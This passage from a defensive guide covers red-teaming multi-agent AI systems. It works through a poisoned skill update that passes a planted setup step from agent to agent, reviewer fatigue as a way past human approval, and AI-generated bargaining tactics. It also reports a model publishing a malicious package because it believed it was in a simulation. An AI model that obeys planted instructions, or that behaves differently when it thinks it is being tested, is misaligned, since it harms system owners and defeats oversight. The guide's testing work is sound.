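Finally, the tester has to repeat the runs and record enough to reproduce them. Yang and colleagues ask for a record of the model specification, the execution settings, the state of the environment and the version of the program that checks the result. Without these, a tester who later sees the attack success rate drop won't know whether the defence improved or the model changed.

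### What to measure

The name of each attack success rate (ASR) should include its unit. Yang and colleagues suggest terms such as "per-run ASR" and "per-message ASR", each with a stated definition of success. The suite should also report a rate for every step of the attack. Measuring AgentWorm's phases separately, for example, revealed that some agents passed the attack on without running its payload.

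A single score can hide differences between agents. An and colleagues measure how strongly attacks spread by averaging the success rates of the malicious agents, weighted by each agent's distance from the final answer. Suppose an agent one step away succeeds 80% of the time and an agent three steps away succeeds 40% of the time. The score is (1 × 80 + 3 × 40) / 4 = 50%. Two agents that each succeed 50% of the time would get the same score, so the score may help to rank systems, but an owner can't tell from it which agent to fix.

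Tests should be designed so that harm leaves evidence outside the conversation, such as a changed file or a planted test string that turns up where it shouldn't. An agent's statement that it acted is weak evidence, and so is the attack text itself. *Securing the AI Agent* describes a scanner that writes its own hostile inputs, so it sensibly counts a tool as vulnerable only if the tool's response shows the damage.

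A test suite must also measure how well a system does ordinary work, and report this alongside the security results. On medical questions with GPT-4o-mini, An and colleagues never managed to hijack CAMEL, but it answered only about 7% of the questions correctly with no attack. They conclude that it often failed to carry out instructions of any kind. A defence called AGrail cut hijacking of the coding system MetaGPT from 79% to 12%, but the share of coding tasks MetaGPT completed without an attack fell from 58% to 7%.

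A defence can also help against one attack and worsen another. Repeating the user's task after the untrusted text reduced hijacking of MetaGPT from 79% to 10% but increased information theft from 60% to 72%. An and colleagues think theft increased because those attacks were part of an apparently legitimate task, so repeating the task reinforced them. A tester who tried only hijacking would have missed this and recommended the defence.

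The suite should record how often alarms sound on harmless work and whether they sound before or after the damage. If the system asks a person to approve risky actions, the suite should test that step too. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* reports that bypassing human approval was the weakness its red team exploited most consistently over 12 months. Sometimes reviewers grew tired of requests, and sometimes each step in a series looked acceptable on its own but the combination was not. A test with one conspicuous request and a fresh reviewer would miss both problems.

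Recovery is the measure testers most often leave out. Yang and colleagues stress that stopping an attack from spreading doesn't undo the changes it has already made to memory, files or permissions. After cleanup, the tester should give the agents new work and check whether the harm returns.

### A worked case: an approved skill that changes

Suppose the shop's researcher has a skill for finding exchange-rate services. The owner read and approved the first version, but automatic updates are on. The second version adds an instruction for the researcher to list an extra setup step in its reports. That step creates an empty marker file with a random name.

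The researcher can't run commands, so the file can appear only if another agent acts on the report. The attack has to pass through these steps:

1. The software installs the altered update.
2. The researcher loads the skill and includes the extra step in its report.
3. The orchestrator gives the step to the coder as a task.
4. The coder runs it, and a separate program finds the marker file on the disk.

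The tester uses an isolated copy of the agent team, with a private registry and saved web pages, so nothing can reach the internet. Each run starts from a fresh copy and uses the same request, which asks the agents to show prices in a second currency. The table gives invented results for 100 runs per row.

| Condition | Step in the researcher's report | Orchestrator assigns it | Marker file exists | Currency task finished | Runs with an alarm |
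|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team, approved version | 0 | 0 | 0 | 92 | 3 |
| Team, honest update | 0 | 0 | 0 | 91 | 9 |
| Team, altered update | 62 | 41 | 30 | 90 | 14 |
| Team, altered update, with the step deleted before the orchestrator reads the report | 60 | 0 | 0 | 91 | 8 |
| One agent with all the tools, altered update | Not applicable | Not applicable | 12 | 88 | 10 |

The file never appears with the approved version or the honest update, so the planted instruction is the likely cause. With the altered update, the per-run ASR is 30%. The researcher passes the step on in 62% of runs, the orchestrator assigns it in 66% of those (41 of 62), and the coder runs it in 73% of the runs where it is assigned (30 of 41), so no agent reliably blocks the attack. Deleting the step from the report removes the harm, which confirms that the attack travelled through the report.

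A single agent with all the tools creates the file in 12 runs. The difference of 18 percentage points has a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 29 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. In Yang and colleagues' terms, interaction amplified the attack. The tester still can't tell which part of the interaction was responsible, because merging the agents removed the report and also put the web pages and the shell in one context. Letting the coder read the skill's original instruction, with the rest of the team in place, would help separate the effects of these two changes.

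The owner probably wouldn't notice the attack, since the team finishes the currency task almost as often as before. The monitor doesn't help much either, because it raises an alarm in 14 attacked runs and 9 runs with an honest update, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Suppose only 5 of the 30 runs with a marker file set off an alarm, and only 2 of those alarms came before the coder ran the command. Reporting "14% detected" would then make the monitor look much better than it is.

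To test recovery, the tester makes two copies of the system after each of the 100 attacked runs. On one copy, the tester removes the skill, restarts the team and gives it another task. A new marker file appears in 9 of the 100 runs, including 3 where none appeared the first time, because the researcher had saved the step in the team's notes. On the other copy, the tester does the same but also clears the notes, and no new file appears in any run. With 100 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

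The owner could now turn off automatic updates, pin the approved version and repeat the test. A working pin should stop the attack before the researcher reads anything. If the step still appears in a report, the pin has failed, as it did in the products affected by Plugin4Shell.

The drawback of a harmless marker is that a model may create an empty file even if it would refuse to copy passwords. In *Skill-Inject*, most models obeyed plainly harmful instructions less often than ambiguous ones. The 30% therefore measures how often the route is open and could overstate how often a theft would succeed. A second set of runs with fake passwords and a fake destination inside the sandbox would give a better estimate.

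### What existing tools offer

No existing tool covers this whole specification, but several cover useful parts of it.

In A2ASecBench, Li and colleagues built an adapter that makes attacks easier to reuse. A language model takes a general description of an attack and a description of a system, then writes test cases for that system, so the same attack can be tried on a travel service and a hospital. The system must still have the feature that the attack targets. Only three of the six attacks applied to LangGraph, because its agents don't search for one another or expose the half-finished tasks that flooding relies on. A tester should also check the generated cases by hand, since a case that no longer carries out the original attack would look like a successful defence.

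ACIArena is the broadest of these tools for testing attacks that spread within a team of agents. *Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems* (Sharma and King, 2025) calls such attacks agent cascading injection. ACIArena's 1,356 cases combine 28 attacks with problems in mathematics, coding, science and medicine. Attacks can arrive through an agent's inputs, its role description or messages the attacker alters in transit. Testers can add new systems, attacks and defences through a common interface.

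ACIArena's main scores are based only on the agent team's final response, so they could miss a coding agent that deletes files and then gives a correct answer. An and colleagues tested only GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, and say they left out GPT-5 and Gemini 3 because of cost. The reported percentages are too old to guide a purchase, but the tests can be reused.

*Securing the AI Agent*, the June 2026 report on Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, describes a tool for an earlier line of defence. It inspects tool servers and skills, then probes a working agent through conversation for data leaks, misuse of tools, hidden instructions and unauthorised access. It skips attacks on abilities the agent lacks and stops probing for a weakness once it has confirmed one case. This is a good way to find problems cheaply, but it can't measure how often attacks succeed. The tool never runs the skills it inspects,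 and its conversational tests target one agent at a time.

On Tencent's own benchmark, the skill scanner caught 94.9% to 99.7% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 1.2% to 18.7% of harmless ones, depending on the model behind it. On Guo and colleagues' benchmark, AI-Infra-Guard caught 86.6% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 15.5% of harmless ones. The versions and models may differ between the two tests, but an owner should give more weight to the independent result.

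Microsoft's generator addresses a different weakness: human testers tend to think of attacks that would fool humans. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues gave a language model 2,500 Wikipedia articles on subjects from poker to climate science and had it turn each into about 12 bargaining tactics, roughly 30,000 in all. One tactic cited an invented treaty that capped the price of coffee.

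One experiment tested the generated tactics in a simple market with one buyer and one seller. Each coffee bean was worth $4 to the seller and $8 to the buyer, so the seller lost money if it accepted less than $4. In 1,000 rounds between two GPT-5 agents without special tactics, neither side ever did worse than it would have by walking away. When the buyer used the tactics, the seller lost money in 0.5% of rounds on GPT-5, 0.2% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 17.1% on the much smaller Qwen3-4B.

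Huang and colleagues conclude that unusual tactics succeed where familiar ones fail. They report that models resisted familiar tactics well, but they don't give a loss rate for a similar number of familiar tactics, so part of the effect might come from giving the buyer any tactic at all. The generator is still an easy way to add variety to a suite whose attacks have all come from the same few people.

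### What official guidance offers

Official guidance is more useful for identifying risks than for measuring them. Sotiropoulos and colleagues mention code samples and a practice platform called FinBot alongside the OWASP list for agents, but owners still have to write tests for their own systems. For owners who prefer to buy a testing product, NHI Mgmt Group's *OWASP agentic AI red teaming raises the bar for AI security* describes separate OWASP criteria, which include evidence on tool use, coordination between agents and work that passes through MCP.

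MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI, has added techniques such as poisoning an agent's memory and changing its configuration (*Updates*, 2025). The security company Zenity helped add 14 agent techniques and sub-techniques. According to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, the catalogue had 84 techniques by November 2025 and gained more for agents in February 2026.

Testers can use the catalogue's scale of evidence to decide what to test first. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" if a real attacker has used it. On this scale, hostile updates are realized, Microsoft's relay message is demonstrated, and Arif and colleagues' two-part attack is feasible.

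The US standards institute NIST has proposed separate sets of security controls for single-agent and multi-agent systems. In January 2026, it asked for advice on how to measure and improve the security of agents (NIST, 2026), which suggests that it did not consider the measurement problem solved.

The Cloud Security Alliance's red-teaming guide gives steps for checking supply-chain risks and the ways agents depend on one another. The Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) examines how well PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source testing toolkit, supports such work, including multi-agent attacks. Microsoft's red team has added supply-chain compromise and false claims of authority between agents to its list of agent failures, and warns that testing a model alone won't reveal the false claims.

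In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) scored 16 sets of guidance against 193 threats. They found that OWASP's work on agents had the highest coverage, at 65.3%, but that no guidance covered most of any one category of threat. These findings seem inconsistent, possibly because the three-point scale runs from 1 to 3. Guidance that covered nothing would then score 33%, and 65.3% would be just under halfway between no coverage and full coverage. The researchers also drew up the threats with generative AI and had an expert check them, so the ranking is more useful as a rough guide than as a measurement.

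| Source | Components | Contact between agents | What an owner must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Fake or misleading agent cards | Admission, messages and delegation | Updates, delayed effects and recovery |
| An and colleagues | Poisoned memory and tool descriptions | Messages, roles and final answers | Changing membership, verified actions and current models |
| *Securing the AI Agent* | Scans of skills and tool servers | None in its conversational tests | Runs with the skills installed, team tests and success rates |
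| Huang and colleagues | None | Bargaining between two agents | Tools, larger teams and a comparison with familiar tactics |
| OWASP list | Supply-chain risks | Insecure messages and cascading failures | Test cases and success criteria |
| MITRE ATLAS | Changed agent configuration | Poisoned memory and conversation threads | Test cases and success criteria |
| NIST | Proposed security controls | Proposed multi-agent controls | Tests of whether the controls work |

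### What to run first on a small budget

Tests of the software around the model are the easiest useful tests to run. They usually give the same result every time, so a few runs are enough.

1. List every skill, plugin, tool server and configuration file, and which agent can use it. Microsoft recommends including tool descriptions and prompt templates.
2. Change the code behind a pinned version and see whether the agent installs it. Then uninstall a component and look for leftover settings, notes and scheduled tasks.
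3. Give forged files to the weakest model that reads outside material, with no team around it. Wang and Mannby's results suggest that this would expose many of the failures that appear when a stronger model delegates to it.
4. Run one complete path, such as the altered skill, from the update to the marker file.
5. If the path holds, let an adaptive attacker try it for a fixed number of rounds.

For the fourth test, the owner can start with the altered update and a few clean runs, and add the other controls later. If the marker file appears, the owner knows there is something to fix, and the other controls will help find the best place to fix it. If the file doesn't appear in 59 independent runs, its true rate is probably below 5%. At an assumed $1 per run, those runs and 20 clean ones would cost $79, compared with $700 for the full worked case, including the recovery tests.

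Stopping a test after the first successful attack saves money, but the owner shouldn't then quote a success rate, because an attack that first works on the third run could have a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 84%.

### What a pass does not establish

A pass applies only to the models, components, permissions and links between agents that were tested. If the shop's owner switches the researcher to a cheaper model, the earlier result for that path no longer holds. If a skill fetches a web page, a change to that page can invalidate the result even when the owner changes nothing, so those tests need repeating on a schedule as well as after updates.

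A pass also doesn't cover attacks that nobody thought to include. Fifty-nine clean runs put an upper bound on the success rate of the attack tested, against that version of the agent team. They provide little evidence about a better-written attack, and almost none about two components that are harmful only together.

The agents may also behave differently if they suspect they are being tested. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package partly because it believed it was in a simulation, and another model might become more careful for the same reason. Realistic file names, histories and tasks reduce this problem, but testers can't be sure they have removed it.

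A test suite can estimate how often a particular attack would succeed if someone tried it. Even a thorough suite can't predict how likely an attack is next year, because that depends on how many attackers choose the shop or a component it uses, how many attempts they make and what they stand to gain.
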